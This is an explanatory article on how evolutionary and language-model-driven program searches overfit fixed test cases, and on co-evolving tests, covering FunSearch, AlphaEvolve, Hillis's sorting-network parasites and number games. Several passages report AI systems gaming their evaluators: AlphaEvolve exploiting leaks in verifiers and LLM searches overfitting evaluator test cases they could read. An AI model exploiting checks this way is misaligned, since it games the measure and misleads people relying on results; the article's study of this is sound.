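# Overfitting an evolutionary search to fixed test cases, and co-evolving the tests with the candidates

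## Why selection on a fixed test set produces designs that fail elsewhere

Evolutionary search is a design method in which a computer makes altered copies of existing designs, scores each copy, keeps the ones with the best scores and repeats the process from those. Engineers have used it to design electronic circuits, robot controllers, mathematical formulas and computer programs. Since 2023 it has also become a common way to get new algorithms from large language models, which write the altered copies.

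The scores usually come from running each design on test cases (inputs, scenarios or problem instances). Nobody can run a design on every case it will meet, so the search uses a sample, which in many projects stays the same throughout. A design may then score well because it is good or because it happens to suit that sample. The score alone can't distinguish the two, and a long search tends to accumulate both kinds of gain. Overfitting is a gain on the cases used for selection without a matching gain in true performance, meaning performance across all the cases that matter or as measured in real use.

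Researchers have looked for ways around this for decades. One simple way is to check the winning design on cases not used in the search. A more ambitious one is to change the test cases during the search, or to evolve them alongside the designs. But evolved tests also need scores, and it is far from obvious how to score them. A test could be rewarded for defeating designs, for distinguishing good designs from bad ones, or for predicting how designs will perform in practice.

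### The loop, with and without a language model

A candidate is any one design under selection, and an evaluator is whatever turns a candidate into a score. *Evolving Evolutionary Algorithms with Patterns* (Oltean, 2021) gives a very small version of the search loop in pseudocode. The loop alters candidate a to make candidate b, scores b, and replaces a with b if b scores better. Larger versions hold a whole population. They pick each parent by taking two candidates at random and keeping the one with the better score, then mix the parents' parts and alter the result. In every version, what survives depends only on the score. Oltean, whose candidates are themselves evolutionary algorithms, concedes at the outset that such a search can tune an algorithm to particular problems but doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will do well on new ones.

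Before language models, people who evolved programs had to design the permitted edits by hand for each problem, because arbitrary edits to code mostly produce nonsense. FunSearch, introduced by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, uses a language model to write the changes instead. The user supplies a scoring function and a program skeleton with one function left open, such as the rule for choosing which point to add next to a growing set. FunSearch takes two earlier programs from its database, favouring high scorers, and puts them in a prompt as versions 0 and 1 of the open function, with the lower-scoring one first. The language model writes version 2. An evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs and combines the results into one number, such as the mean. FunSearch discards programs that exceed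 their limits or give invalid output, and stores the rest as possible parents. To keep the population from becoming too uniform, it splits the programs into "islands". Every four hours it clears the weaker half of the islands and restarts each from one strong program on a surviving island. The published results took about a million samples from the model.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, and that a single evaluation can run for hours. Outside mathematics, *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an evolved scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide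 computing resources. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announces that the system opened to every Google Cloud customer in July 2026. An open-source counterpart, *OpenEvolve* (2025), appeared six days after DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. The user starts an OpenEvolve run with a program file and an evaluator file, and any requirement missing from the evaluator file has no effect on which programs survive.

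### How picking the best inflates its score

A candidate that passes 70% of all possible cases will pass all of 20 independent test cases with probability 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. Among 100,000 candidates of the same quality, about 80 will pass all 20.

Suppose the pool also holds ten excellent candidates that pass 99% of all cases. Each has a chance of 0.99^20, about 0.82, of passing all 20, so about eight of them do. Someone who picks at random among the perfect scorers gets a mediocre candidate ten times out of eleven. The error comes from treating a score selected as the best of many as if it came from a single candidate tested alone, and it occurs even when the cases are fair and every score is accurate. With 100 cases, almost certainly none of the mediocre candidates passes them all (the chance for each is 0.7^100, about 3 in 10^16), while three or four of the excellent ones still do.

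Scores short of perfect show the same effect. If a candidate's true pass rate is p, its score on n independent cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7 and n = 100, that comes to about 4.6 percentage points. Suppose N candidates all have this same true pass rate and their errors are roughly normal and independent. The chance that one score lands z standard errors above the truth falls off about as fast as e^(−z²/2). The best of N sits near the point where that chance equals 1/N, and solving for z gives

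expected best score ≈ p + standard error × √(2 ln N).

For a thousand candidates, the formula gives a multiplier of about 3.7, so the winner scores around 87% even though every candidate's true score is 70%. The formula runs slightly high at this size. The exact multiplier is nearer 3.2, which gives a winning score of 85%. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the formula's multiplier only to 5.3, so the inflation grows slowly with the length of the search. It also shrinks slowly as test cases are added, since halving it takes four times as many cases.

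When candidates differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If true pass rates vary across the pool with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, then on average 5²/(5² + 4.6²), or 54%, of a candidate's lead over the pool is real. This fraction falls as a search converges, because the candidates become more alike while the noise stays the same. With a true standard deviation of 1 point, less than 5% of a lead is real, so late improvements on a small test set deserve the most suspicion. Similarity between candidates also has an opposing effect. Offspring tend to pass and fail the same cases as their parents, so their errors are strongly correlated, and a pool of a thousand relatives behaves like a smaller number of separate candidates.

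### How many cases would be enough

Call a candidate bad if it fails more than a fraction ε of all cases. It passes n independent cases with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is itself at most e^(−εn). With N candidates, the chance that at least one bad candidate passes everything is at most N × e^(−εn). To hold that chance below some small δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (ln N + ln 1/δ) / ε.

For a million candidates, a tolerated failure rate of 10% and a 5% risk of accepting a candidate that fails more often than that, the search needs (13.8 + 3.0)/0.1, or about 168, test cases. Since so few cases seem to be enough for a million candidates, overfitting would seem easy to avoid.

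The derivation adds up probabilities over N candidates and assumes that the list of candidates doesn't depend on the test cases. This is true if a program generates candidates blindly, but not in an evolutionary search, where the second generation depends on how the first one scored, so different cases would have led to different candidates. N therefore has to count every candidate the search could have reached under any set of cases, including those it never scored. If the candidates are programs of 100 symbols with 1,000 choices for each symbol, N is 10^300 and the bound requires about 6,940 cases. Since ln N grows in proportion to the length of the program, so does the number of cases.

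A program could be a lookup table, with one special rule for each of the 168 test cases and nothing sensible for any other input. A blind sample of a million programs will almost never contain this table, but a search can build it one rule at a time, because each new rule raises the score by 1/168 and selection keeps every increase. The search may complete the table after scoring far fewer than a million candidates.

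The bound covers the worst case, and many searches overfit less than it allows. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) reports that methods evolved with Claude, Anthropic's language model, generalized better than others in a setting where classical theory predicts overfitting because of the many input features. The paper conjectures that the model's prior knowledge and the all-or-nothing character of selection limited overfitting. The bound can take prior knowledge into account. If each program is given a weight before anyone chooses the cases, and the weights add up to at most one, the same derivation works with ln(1/weight) in place of ln N. A language model that has learned from human code gives short, general rules a high weight and an arbitrary table of 168 answers almost none. FunSearch also favors shorter programs when it selects parents.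 This protection is lost once the model can read the test cases, because it can then easily write the lookup table.

### Three different failures

Selection on too few cases explains only part of the distance between a winner's score and its true performance. That distance is the sum of three gaps:

- the score on the test cases, minus the average score over everything the source of those cases could have produced;
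- the average over that source, minus the average over the cases that matter;
- the average over the cases that matter, minus true performance.

A large first gap means the search used too few test cases. The middle gap opens when a candidate later meets cases that differ in kind from those used to select it, which researchers call distribution shift. Examples include packing rules that do well only on one benchmark's instances and evolved systems programs with weaknesses that their benchmark workloads never trigger. The last gap opens when the evaluator measures the wrong thing.

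*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that happens to separate the first two gaps. Three search systems driven by language models evolved programs for filtering signals. The systems could read the evaluator's source code, including the fixed test cases, in one condition and saw only scores in the other. Each system ran three times in each condition. The researchers then scored the resulting programs on the original cases, on new cases from the same families, and on new kinds of signal and noise. The averages over the three systems are as follows, with the last row computed from unrounded values.

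| | Original cases | New cases, same families | New kinds of signal and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator readable | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Evaluator hidden | 0.702 | 0.698 | 0.704 |
| Gain from reading it | 0.093 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

A little under half of the gain vanished on fresh cases of the same families, so that part was specific to the particular cases. About as much again vanished when the kind of case changed, leaving under a tenth. I would not rely heavily on the exact shares, because they come from one task with three runs per setting, and the systems disagreed. One kept a gain of 0.066 on the new kinds of signal, while the other two each ended 0.020 below their hidden-evaluator versions. The source code also describes the task and the scoring rule, which can legitimately help a search.

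In the middle row, the evaluator was hidden and the systems still selected on the same fixed cases, yet their programs did about equally well everywhere. In the paper's main experiments, most systems get only 50 proposals per run, which gives selection few chances to favor programs that score well by luck. Reading the cases led to overfitting much faster than selection on them did.

On a second task, packing 26 circles into a square, reading the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%. That evaluator scores one specified arrangement, so its single test case is the entire problem and a design has no other cases to fail on. Much of the mathematical work with these systems is like this. FunSearch found its record cap set in eight dimensions, a collection of points with no three in a line, in only 4 of 140 runs. Picking the best of 140 does no harm there, because anyone can check the set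 itself. Georgiev and colleagues deliberately use this freedom in what they call search mode, where each evolved program only has to improve on the best object found so far and can be useless for anything else. When they want a construction that works for every size, they use a generalizer mode, which scores each program over a range of sizes. For one problem about sets of points over finite fields, the score was an average over many large primes.

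Even when an object can be checked exactly, the check itself can be flawed. The same mathematicians describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited leaks in their verifiers. One source of leaks was testing a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive. A function that dips below zero between those points would pass. Adding further problem sizes would not help, because each would go through the same faulty check. A denser grid leaves less room for this error, and a check that bounds the function between grid points rules it out. Specifying the problem correctly can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints that steered it towards valid solutions.

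Adding test cases from the same source helps only when the problem is too few cases. Addressing distribution shift requires cases from a different source. If the evaluator measures the wrong thing, adding cases only makes its estimate of the wrong quantity less noisy.

### Simple remedies and where they stop

One safeguard is a held-out set of cases, which are used only to check the search's result. *EliteTable* (2026), a search for control programs, archived the winner of each generation and scored the winners on held-out episodes only after the search had finished, so those scores could not influence the search. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that the program must swing upwards, the median change on held-out episodes was negative, although the results would have looked like progress without them.

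A held-out set becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to choose between candidates. Suppose a developer tests 50 candidates on a held-out set of 100 cases, each candidate has a true pass rate of 70%, and the developer ships the one that scores highest. That candidate's score will exceed 70% by about ten points on average. The held-out set has become a second selection set, with the same inflation as the first. The usual solution in machine learning is to keep three sets: one to train on, one to choose among finalists, and one for a single final measurement. Moshaiov and Zadok (2020), in *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counterpropagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation*, discuss an earlier proposal by Pinville and colleagues to apply this scheme to evolved robot controllers, and warn that it may require a prohibitive amount of computation. Even a fresh held-out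 set only detects overfitting and does not help the search avoid it. If its cases come from the same source as the others, it also can't detect distribution shift.

Random resampling goes further by drawing new cases from the source in every generation, so a special rule for one old case stops helping as soon as that case is gone. Luck still helps some candidates in any one generation, but it no longer accumulates across generations. However, comparisons between candidates become noisier. A parent that scored 92% on an easy batch will beat a better child that scores 90% on a hard one, unless the search reruns the parent on the new batch, which takes extra computation. Rare cases are a bigger problem. If one input in 10,000 exposes a weakness and each generation uses 100 random inputs, only about one generation in a hundred will include such an input, so a candidate with that weakness can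 dominate the population for a long time before a test exposes it.

A larger test set takes more runs per candidate, so a search with a fixed budget of runs gets through fewer generations. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaEva*, gave several searches equal budgets of test runs and varied how many cases each candidate faced. In one routing task, testing a generation of ten new candidates on the full pool took 640 runs, so a budget of 6,400 allowed ten generations. On held-out problems, scoring every candidate on the full pool came last or second to last in 11 of 14 combinations of search system, task and language model, which the researchers link to the small number of generations. Testing each candidate on a single case also did poorly, ranking first in one combination and last in six.

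The number of cases needed to score a candidate depends partly on how similarly the cases rank candidates. In the packing task, all the cases ranked a fixed group of candidates identically, so one case was as good as the whole pool for ordering them. On a suite of mathematical test functions, the cases agreed much less, and scoring on a single case did very badly. Nguyen and colleagues' method doesn't fix the number in advance. It scores every candidate on five cases, drops those that a statistical test shows are clearly worse, and adds cases one at a time for the rest. This version ranked first in 8 of the 14 combinations. It uses test runs more efficiently, but it still draws the cases from the same pool.

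Making the test set more varied can help where only making it larger does not. Georgiev and colleagues found that results improved considerably when a single run covered a family of related problems, such as geometric configurations with different numbers of points and dimensions. They also found that AlphaEvolve produced more general programs when they showed it previous best solutions only for small sizes. Together with the signal-filtering experiment, this suggests scoring candidates on a wide range of cases while showing the model few of them. These are lessons from experience, though, not controlled comparisons. A person who adds varied cases by hand can also test only for the weaknesses they think of.

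### Letting the tests evolve

Random resampling gives every test case the same chance of appearing, regardless of the current candidates. In co-evolution, the search selects and varies test cases as well as candidates, and a test's score depends on the candidates it currently faces. There are three main ways to set that score.

- **Adversarial scoring** rewards a test for each candidate that fails it; in its plainest form, which Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, write out, the score is simply the share of candidates that fail.
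- **Informativeness scoring** rewards a test for separating better candidates from worse ones, which Yo and de Jong measure by counting the pairs in which one candidate passes the test and the other fails.
- **Predictive scoring** rewards a test set, or a whole evaluator, for agreement with a more trusted measure of performance, as when *Janus* (2026) keeps or drops cheap evaluators according to real outcomes.

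The rules can score the same test very differently. With ten candidates, a test that all ten fail gets the highest possible adversarial score but separates no pairs. If every test were like that, all candidates would tie at zero and selection could not distinguish between them, a state called disengagement. A test that five pass and five fail gets half the highest adversarial score but separates 25 pairs, the most possible for a pass-or-fail test with ten candidates. It may still be a poor test, because the five may pass thanks to a quirk that has no bearing on real use, and neither counting failures nor counting pairs would reveal that.

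## Sorting networks and the first evolving test cases

Cartlidge recounts in *Rules of Engagement* (2004) that the first search to solve a problem with evolving tests looked for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a list of exchanges that stays the same whatever the input. Each exchange compares the numbers at two given positions and swaps them if the larger comes first. The aim is to sort every possible input with as few exchanges as possible.

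Four numbers need five exchanges. Cartlidge's example starts from the list 4, 9, 8, 2:

| Positions compared | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 4, 8, 9, 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 2, 8, 9, 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 2, 8, 9, 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 2, 8, 4, 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 2, 4, 8, 9 |

Sixteen numbers can arrive in about 21 trillion different orders, far too many to try, but a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every sequence of numbers. Without its fifth exchange, the network in the example outputs 2, 8, 4, 9, with 8 wrongly ahead of 4. Replacing each number in the input with 1 if it is at least 8 and with 0 if it is smaller gives 0, 1, 1, 0. An exchange depends only on which number is larger, so the ones end up where 8 and 9 did, and the output is 0, 1, 0, 1, which is also out of order. Any failure on numbers can be turned into a failure on zeros and ones in this way, so a network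 that never fails on zeros and ones never fails on numbers.

This zero-one rule means that 2^16 (65,536) tests are enough to show whether a 16-input network works. Computers can now check much larger networks this way. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI agent's checking program ran all 2^31 patterns, about two billion, through a 31-input network in 8 to 15 seconds. The agent didn't find a network with fewer exchanges than the record of 180.

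Checking only a sample of the patterns is a much weaker test. The four-input network without its last exchange still sorts 14 of the 16 patterns, failing only on 0110 and 1001, so it would pass a test of ten randomly drawn patterns about 26% of the time.

### Hillis's networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, worked on sorting networks with 16 inputs, for which people had repeatedly been wrong about the best possible result. In 1962 Bose and Nelson gave a 65-exchange method and conjectured that this was the minimum. Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, got to 63 in 1964. Shapiro reached 62 in 1969, and Green reached 60 later that year. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* still lists Green's 60 as the smallest known size, with a proven lower bound of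 57.

Hillis evolved 65,536 networks at once on a grid whose opposite edges were joined. Each network carried two copies of a list of 60 exchanges. Where the copies agreed, the network got that exchange once, and where they differed, it got both, so it had 60 to 120 exchanges in total. Hillis allowed the longer forms because shortening a correct network may be easier than repairing a short faulty one. The score measured only how well a network sorted, but networks became short anyway because the offspring of parents with mismatched copies tended to lose exchanges they needed.

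Hillis began every starting network with the same 32 exchanges that opened most of the best 16-input networks known at the time. Sergeev (2018), in *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks*, explains that these exchanges put the smallest and largest numbers in their final places and leave the rest partly ordered. *New Bounds on Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) counts the zero-one patterns that can come out of openings of this kind, and finds 6 for four inputs and 20 for eight. For 16 inputs the count is 168, down from 65,536. Hillis's search therefore started with about half of a good network in place and had to find the other, harder half.

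In the version without evolving tests, Hillis scored each network by the share of test inputs it sorted, which he estimated from a random sample. The better-scoring half of the population survived and mated with near neighbours on the grid. Runs lasted up to 5,000 generations. Typically, one or a few equally good solutions appeared early and spread until each dominated its own region. Crosses between regions mostly failed, and progress usually stopped. The best network had 65 exchanges, as many as Bose and Nelson's.

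Hillis saw two causes. The first was local optima. Once the population had settled on a reasonable network, most routes to a better one passed through worse ones. The second was that the tests had become too easy. After the first few generations, almost every viable network sorted most of them, so the test results did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

Hillis was trying to make the search faster and keep it from getting stuck, and neither problem is overfitting. A network stuck at a local optimum may have an accurate score, and a test that every network passes wastes computation without favouring any of them. He reports no comparison between scores on the tests used for selection and scores on all 65,536 patterns, which would be needed to measure overfitting.

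His remedy was a second population on the same grid. Each member, which he called a parasite, was a group of 10 to 20 tests. The network at a given location was run on the tests of the parasite there. The scoring was adversarial, since the network got credit for each test it passed and the parasite got credit for each test the network failed. The parasites reproduced and mutated by the same procedure as the networks.

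Suppose a region of the grid has filled up with networks that share a flaw affecting one pattern in a thousand. A random group of 15 tests exposes the flaw only about 1.5% of the time, so a network that repairs it gains almost nothing. But parasites that contain the affected patterns score well and multiply. Once a typical local group has five of these patterns, the flawed networks score 10 out of 15, and a network that repairs the flaw can score 15. It can win even if the repair breaks some other pattern that the local parasites don't contain, so the population can leave a local optimum.

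The score also no longer estimates true performance. A network that sorts 99.9% of all patterns now gets 67%, and only the full zero-one check can measure how good it is. Nothing in the scoring makes networks keep an old repair after the parasites stop testing for that fault, which is one way cycling can begin.

Hillis reports that runs with parasites gave consistently better and faster results. Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while those with parasites did not, even after tens of thousands. Each generation also took less time, since a few well-chosen tests per network were enough. The best network had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

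### What 65 against 61 can show

Anyone can run all 65,536 patterns through the 61-exchange network, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky sample of tests. It shows that a search with evolving tests can find a network this small, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the parasites.

Hillis reports each method's best result but not the number of runs, and the best result tends to improve with more runs. If a method has a 5% chance per run of reaching 61 exchanges, it will do so at least once in ten runs 40% of the time, and at least once in fifty runs 92% of the time. Two equally good methods could easily end up with different best results. Hillis says the improvement was consistent, which counts against this explanation, but he gives no averages or spread to show how large it was.

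Hillis also tried changing the tests over time and using different tests in different parts of the grid, without evolving them. He reports no figures for either method and describes only the evolving version in detail, because it gave the most interesting results. Some of the gain may therefore have come simply from varying the tests rather than from rewarding them for defeating networks.

Other computer searches later matched Green's 60 exchanges, but none has found a network with 59. Sergeev cites three searches whose 60-exchange networks use much less of the standard opening.

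### Disengagement

Finding a test that a network fails is usually much easier than finding a network that passes the test. In *A Host-Parasite Genetic Algorithm for Asymmetric Tasks*, Olsson measured the difference by evolving networks and tests in turn. His algorithm evolved networks until one passed every current test, then evolved tests until every network failed at least one. It kept a test that the latest successful network failed and went back to evolving networks. For six inputs, finding the new test took fewer than 4 generations on average, and finding a network that passed it took 218. For seven inputs, the figures were 10 and 535. Over 50 runs on each task, 97 to 98% of the generations were used to evolve networks.

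If both sides evolve at the same rate, the tests are likely to get ahead. For example, with four networks and three tests, suppose test A defeats only the worst network, test B defeats the two worst, and test C defeats all four. The networks pass 2, 2, 1 and 0 tests, so selection can favor the better ones. Adversarial scoring gives the tests 1, 2 and 4 points, so test C leaves the most copies. If the next generation consists only of copies of C, every network scores zero and every test scores four. The search has disengaged, and both populations drift under random mutation.

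Most mutations to a good network damage it, so the drift usually makes the networks worse. A perfect sorting network may well exist, and it would pass test C, but its existence doesn't help the search while every network in the population fails. Disengagement can also happen when all the networks are perfect. Every test then scores zero and the tests drift, which does little harm if the search can stop there.

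### Rewarding tests for defeating only some candidates

In *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), Cartlidge and Bullock proposed a remedy they called reduced virulence, in which a test earns its highest reward by defeating some candidates and losing to others. They took the idea from biology, where a parasite that spreads through contact between hosts does better if it leaves them well enough to move around.

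Cartlidge's thesis gives the formula in its later form. Let x be a test's ordinary adversarial score divided by the highest such score in the current generation, so that the most successful test has x = 1. Its reward is

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

where λ is a setting between 0.5 and 1. The formula is the same as 1 − (1 − x/λ)², so the reward peaks at x = λ and falls off on both sides. At λ = 1 it always rises with x and ranks tests exactly as ordinary adversarial scoring does. For the three tests above, the rewards are as follows.

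| Test | Networks defeated | Pairs separated | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 4 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

At λ = 0.75, test C loses its lead but still ties with test B. At λ = 0.5, test C gets no reward, and each test's reward is proportional to the number of pairs of networks it separates. This holds whenever the most successful test defeats every candidate, because the formula then becomes 4x(1 − x). Reduced virulence at this setting is therefore a form of informativeness scoring, although Cartlidge and Bullock developed it from an analogy with parasites. The two rules differ when even the most successful test defeats only a few candidates, because the formula then gives the highest reward for defeating half of that smaller number.

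Cartlidge considered rewarding tests directly for the spread of scores they cause among candidates. He preferred the formula because it usually takes less computation and λ can be adjusted to the problem.

He first tried it on a deliberately simple model with two populations of 25 strings, one representing candidates and the other tests. Each string has 100 binary digits, all initially zero. In a contest, the string with more ones wins, and each string faces five random opponents per generation. Mutation favours the tests, because a mutated digit becomes a one with probability 0.5 in a candidate but 0.75 or 0.9 in a test. Without selection, candidates would drift towards 50 ones and tests towards 75 or 90.

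In a typical run with the smaller advantage and ordinary adversarial scoring, the candidates came close to the maximum, then disengaged twice and fell back towards 50 ones. The second disengagement lasted about 250 generations. When Cartlidge repeated the run and switched to λ = 0.75 just before that disengagement, it did not occur. With the larger advantage, the populations disengaged within 50 generations under ordinary scoring and never recovered, whereas using λ = 0.75 from the start kept them engaged throughout.

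Switching after disengagement made no difference. When every test defeats every candidate, x = 1 for every test, so the formula gives them all the same reward whatever λ is. The populations can then re-engage only through random drift.

But moderation gives worse results when disengagement isn't a danger. Cartlidge tested a version in which one population competed against itself, so that the two sides could not disengage. After 600 generations, the average string had 99.1 ones at λ = 1 (ordinary adversarial scoring), 94.8 at λ = 0.75 and 75.1 at λ = 0.5. Cartlidge started work on a version that adjusts λ during a run based on the spread of the scores.

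He also replaced the evolving tests with new random tests in each generation. Most were too easy or too hard to separate the candidates, which stayed at around 60 ones. That was well below what candidates reached against evolving tests with λ = 0.75. It was still above the 50 or so they fell to during disengagement, so evolving tests can do worse than random tests.

A second model is closer to the problem of overfitting. Each test is a string of 100 letters, each H or T, with a coin toss biased toward its more common letter. If the coin lands heads, a candidate, also a string of Hs and Ts, wins by matching at least 30 of the test's Hs. If it lands tails, the candidate must match at least 30 of the Ts. A candidate made almost entirely of Hs does well on heads and badly on tails. Under ordinary adversarial scoring, the candidates in a typical run alternated between mostly H and mostly T. At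 λ = 0.5 they settled on mixed strings that could win some contests either way. Cartlidge also tried a standard method for keeping populations varied, in which candidates share the credit for beating the same test. With ordinary adversarial scoring, this split the candidates into two groups of specialists, one for each letter.

Cartlidge then returned to sorting networks, using 13 inputs and 45 exchanges, the fewest known to sort that many inputs. Unlike Hillis, he did not supply the networks' opening exchanges. He tested each network on one group of 40 lists, so x here depended on how many of them it left unsorted. He compared λ = 1, 0.75 and 0.5, random tests, and an earlier remedy called the phantom parasite, which slightly reduces the reward of any test that wins all its contests. He ran each setting 30 times and measured the share of all zero-one patterns that the best network sorted.

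When networks and tests were paired at random, λ = 0.75 and λ = 0.5 did significantly better than the other three, especially in populations of 25 and 49. The advantage shrank as populations grew to 225, as one would expect if the formula works by preventing disengagement, since a large population is less likely to lose to every test at once. Ordinary adversarial scoring did not significantly beat random tests until the population reached 100. When Cartlidge restricted contests and mating to neighbours on a grid, which is closer to Hillis's arrangement, the two lower settings did better at every population size. He suggests that the tests there repeatedly faced the same families of networks and specialized in their weaknesses.

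Cartlidge's results are better evidence about adversarial scoring than Hillis's two records, because they come from 30 runs per setting and include a comparison against random tests. They are also less favourable to it. They don't contradict Hillis, whose population was almost 300 times as large as Cartlidge's largest and whose networks began with 32 good exchanges. These differences probably made Hillis's networks harder to defeat all at once. Cartlidge calls his results suggestive, not conclusive, because sorting networks are too complicated for him to trace the gain to disengagement with certainty. His measure also gives credit for partial success, but a network that sorts 99% of the patterns is not a sorting network, and a higher average share of patterns sorted doesn't guarantee that a search will find a complete network sooner.

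## Problems with a known answer: what makes a test informative

Sorting networks were too complicated for Cartlidge to say with certainty why one way of scoring tests beat another. Researchers therefore also study artificial problems in which they can calculate a candidate's true performance directly and compare it with the scores that drove the search. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) uses several of these problems and takes its term for them, minimal substrates, from Watson and Pollack, who introduced a family of number games in 2001. In a number game, each candidate is a short list of numbers, and higher numbers are better, but the search receives only the results of contests, not the numbers themselves.

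### Cycling

In Watson and Pollack's intransitive numbers game, each player is a pair of numbers. Two players compare whichever of their numbers are closer together, and the higher one wins. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give three players that beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors:

| Contest | Gap in first number | Gap in second number | Winner |
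|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) against (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 | (0, 0), on the first number |
| (−1, 2) against (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | (−1, 2), on the second number |
| (2, 1) against (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | (2, 1), on the second number |

Suppose a search starts with (2, 1) and replaces its current candidate with any variant that beats it. It may move to (−1, 2), then to (0, 0), then back to (2, 1). The sum of the two numbers goes from 3 to 1 to 0 and back to 3, yet the results look like steady progress because each new candidate beat the one before.

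Funes and Pujals proved that if every variant is a random step of length at most 1, the long-run behavior of such a search depends on the average of the winning steps. If this average isn't zero, the search drifts in that direction at a constant average speed. In the intransitive game, half of the winning steps lower the sum of the two numbers, but on average they lower it by only about 41% as much as the other half raise it. The search therefore improves overall, with many reversals. In a game where the winning steps cancel out exactly, the search wanders at random, and they also showed that a larger population doesn't help. They describe a deceptive game in which each candidate beats its parent, but later candidates are increasingly likely to lose to their distant ancestors.

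Candidates that face a separate population of tests can cycle too, as in Cartlidge's model with strings of Hs and Ts. Williams (2004) explains in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning* that this happens when candidates lose an old ability while adapting to new tests, so the old tests become effective again.

### Over-specialization

De Jong and Pollack (2003), in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, used a game called compare-on-one, in which candidates and tests are both lists of numbers. Only the highest number in a test matters. A candidate passes if its own number in that position is at least as high. They measured progress by a candidate's lowest number, which can keep rising only if the candidate keeps improving in every position.

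Suppose that, by chance, the only tests are (4, 1) and (6, 2), which both check the first number. A candidate (3, 5) fails both. Its offspring (4, 2) passes one, and a further descendant (6, 1) passes both. The score rose from 0 to 1 to 2 while the lowest number fell from 3 to 2 to 1. A test such as (1, 2) would expose the loss, because (6, 1) fails it. But (6, 1) also fails (8, 1), which checks the first number again, so a rule that only counts failures would not favor (1, 2) over (8, 1).

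### Choosing tests that separate candidates

Four candidates and four tests from the same game show how the scoring rules differ:

| Test | A (1, 1) | B (4, 2) | C (2, 4) | D (5, 5) | Candidates defeated | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | fail | fail | fail | fail | 4 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | fail | fail | fail | pass | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | fail | pass | fail | pass | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 3) | fail | fail | pass | pass | 2 | 4 |

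Adversarial scoring picks (9, 0), which every candidate fails. Informativeness scoring ranks that test last and ranks (3, 0) and (0, 3) joint first. Together, these two tests give A a score of 0, B and C 1, and D 2, which matches their true standing. If the search kept (3, 0) and (5, 0) instead, C would score 0, the same as A, because neither test checks the second number.

Counting pairs doesn't guarantee that both numbers stay under test. A near-copy of (3, 0), such as (3, 1), also separates four pairs, and copies like this could displace (0, 3). Yo and de Jong reduce this risk with weighted informativeness, which splits the credit for each separation among all the tests that make it. For the four tests in the table, (3, 0) and (0, 3) each get 2.83 points. Adding (3, 1) as a fifth test cuts (3, 0) to 1.58 points, the same as its near-copy, while (0, 3) falls only to 2.75.

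### When a few tests are as good as all of them

The test (3, 0) puts B ahead of C, and (0, 3) puts C ahead of B. De Jong and Pollack count these as two distinctions. They call a set of tests a complete evaluation set if it makes every distinction between the current candidates that any possible test could make. The four candidates in the table allow seven distinctions: B, C and D can each come out ahead of A, D can come out ahead of B and of C, and B and C can each come out ahead of the other. The tests (3, 0) and (0, 3) make all seven, so they form a complete evaluation set.

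De Jong and Pollack's theorem, which they set out more fully in a 2004 article, concerns problems with underlying objectives, such as the separate numbers in a number game. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. De Jong and Pollack proved that a search that treats each test in a complete set as an objective finds exactly the same dominance relations as it would by using the underlying objectives directly.

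The theorem assumes that candidate a is better than candidate b on some underlying objective if and only if some possible test gives a the better result. To prove the theorem, suppose a dominates b on a complete set of tests, but b is better on some objective. Then some possible test gives b the better result. Because the set is complete, it also contains such a test, which contradicts the assumption that a dominates b. A similar argument proves the other direction.

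A complete set doesn't have to be large. Lichodzijewski and Heywood (2007) point out in *Pareto-Coevolutionary Genetic Programming for Problem Decomposition in Multi-Class Classification* that there are at most n² − n distinctions for n candidates, and one test for each is enough. So 50 candidates need at most 2,450 tests, however many possible tests exist. In *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, De Jong describes the result as ideal evaluation from a limited set of opponents. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find those tests. If only one input in a billion separates two candidates, a complete set must include such an input, and the search may never find it.

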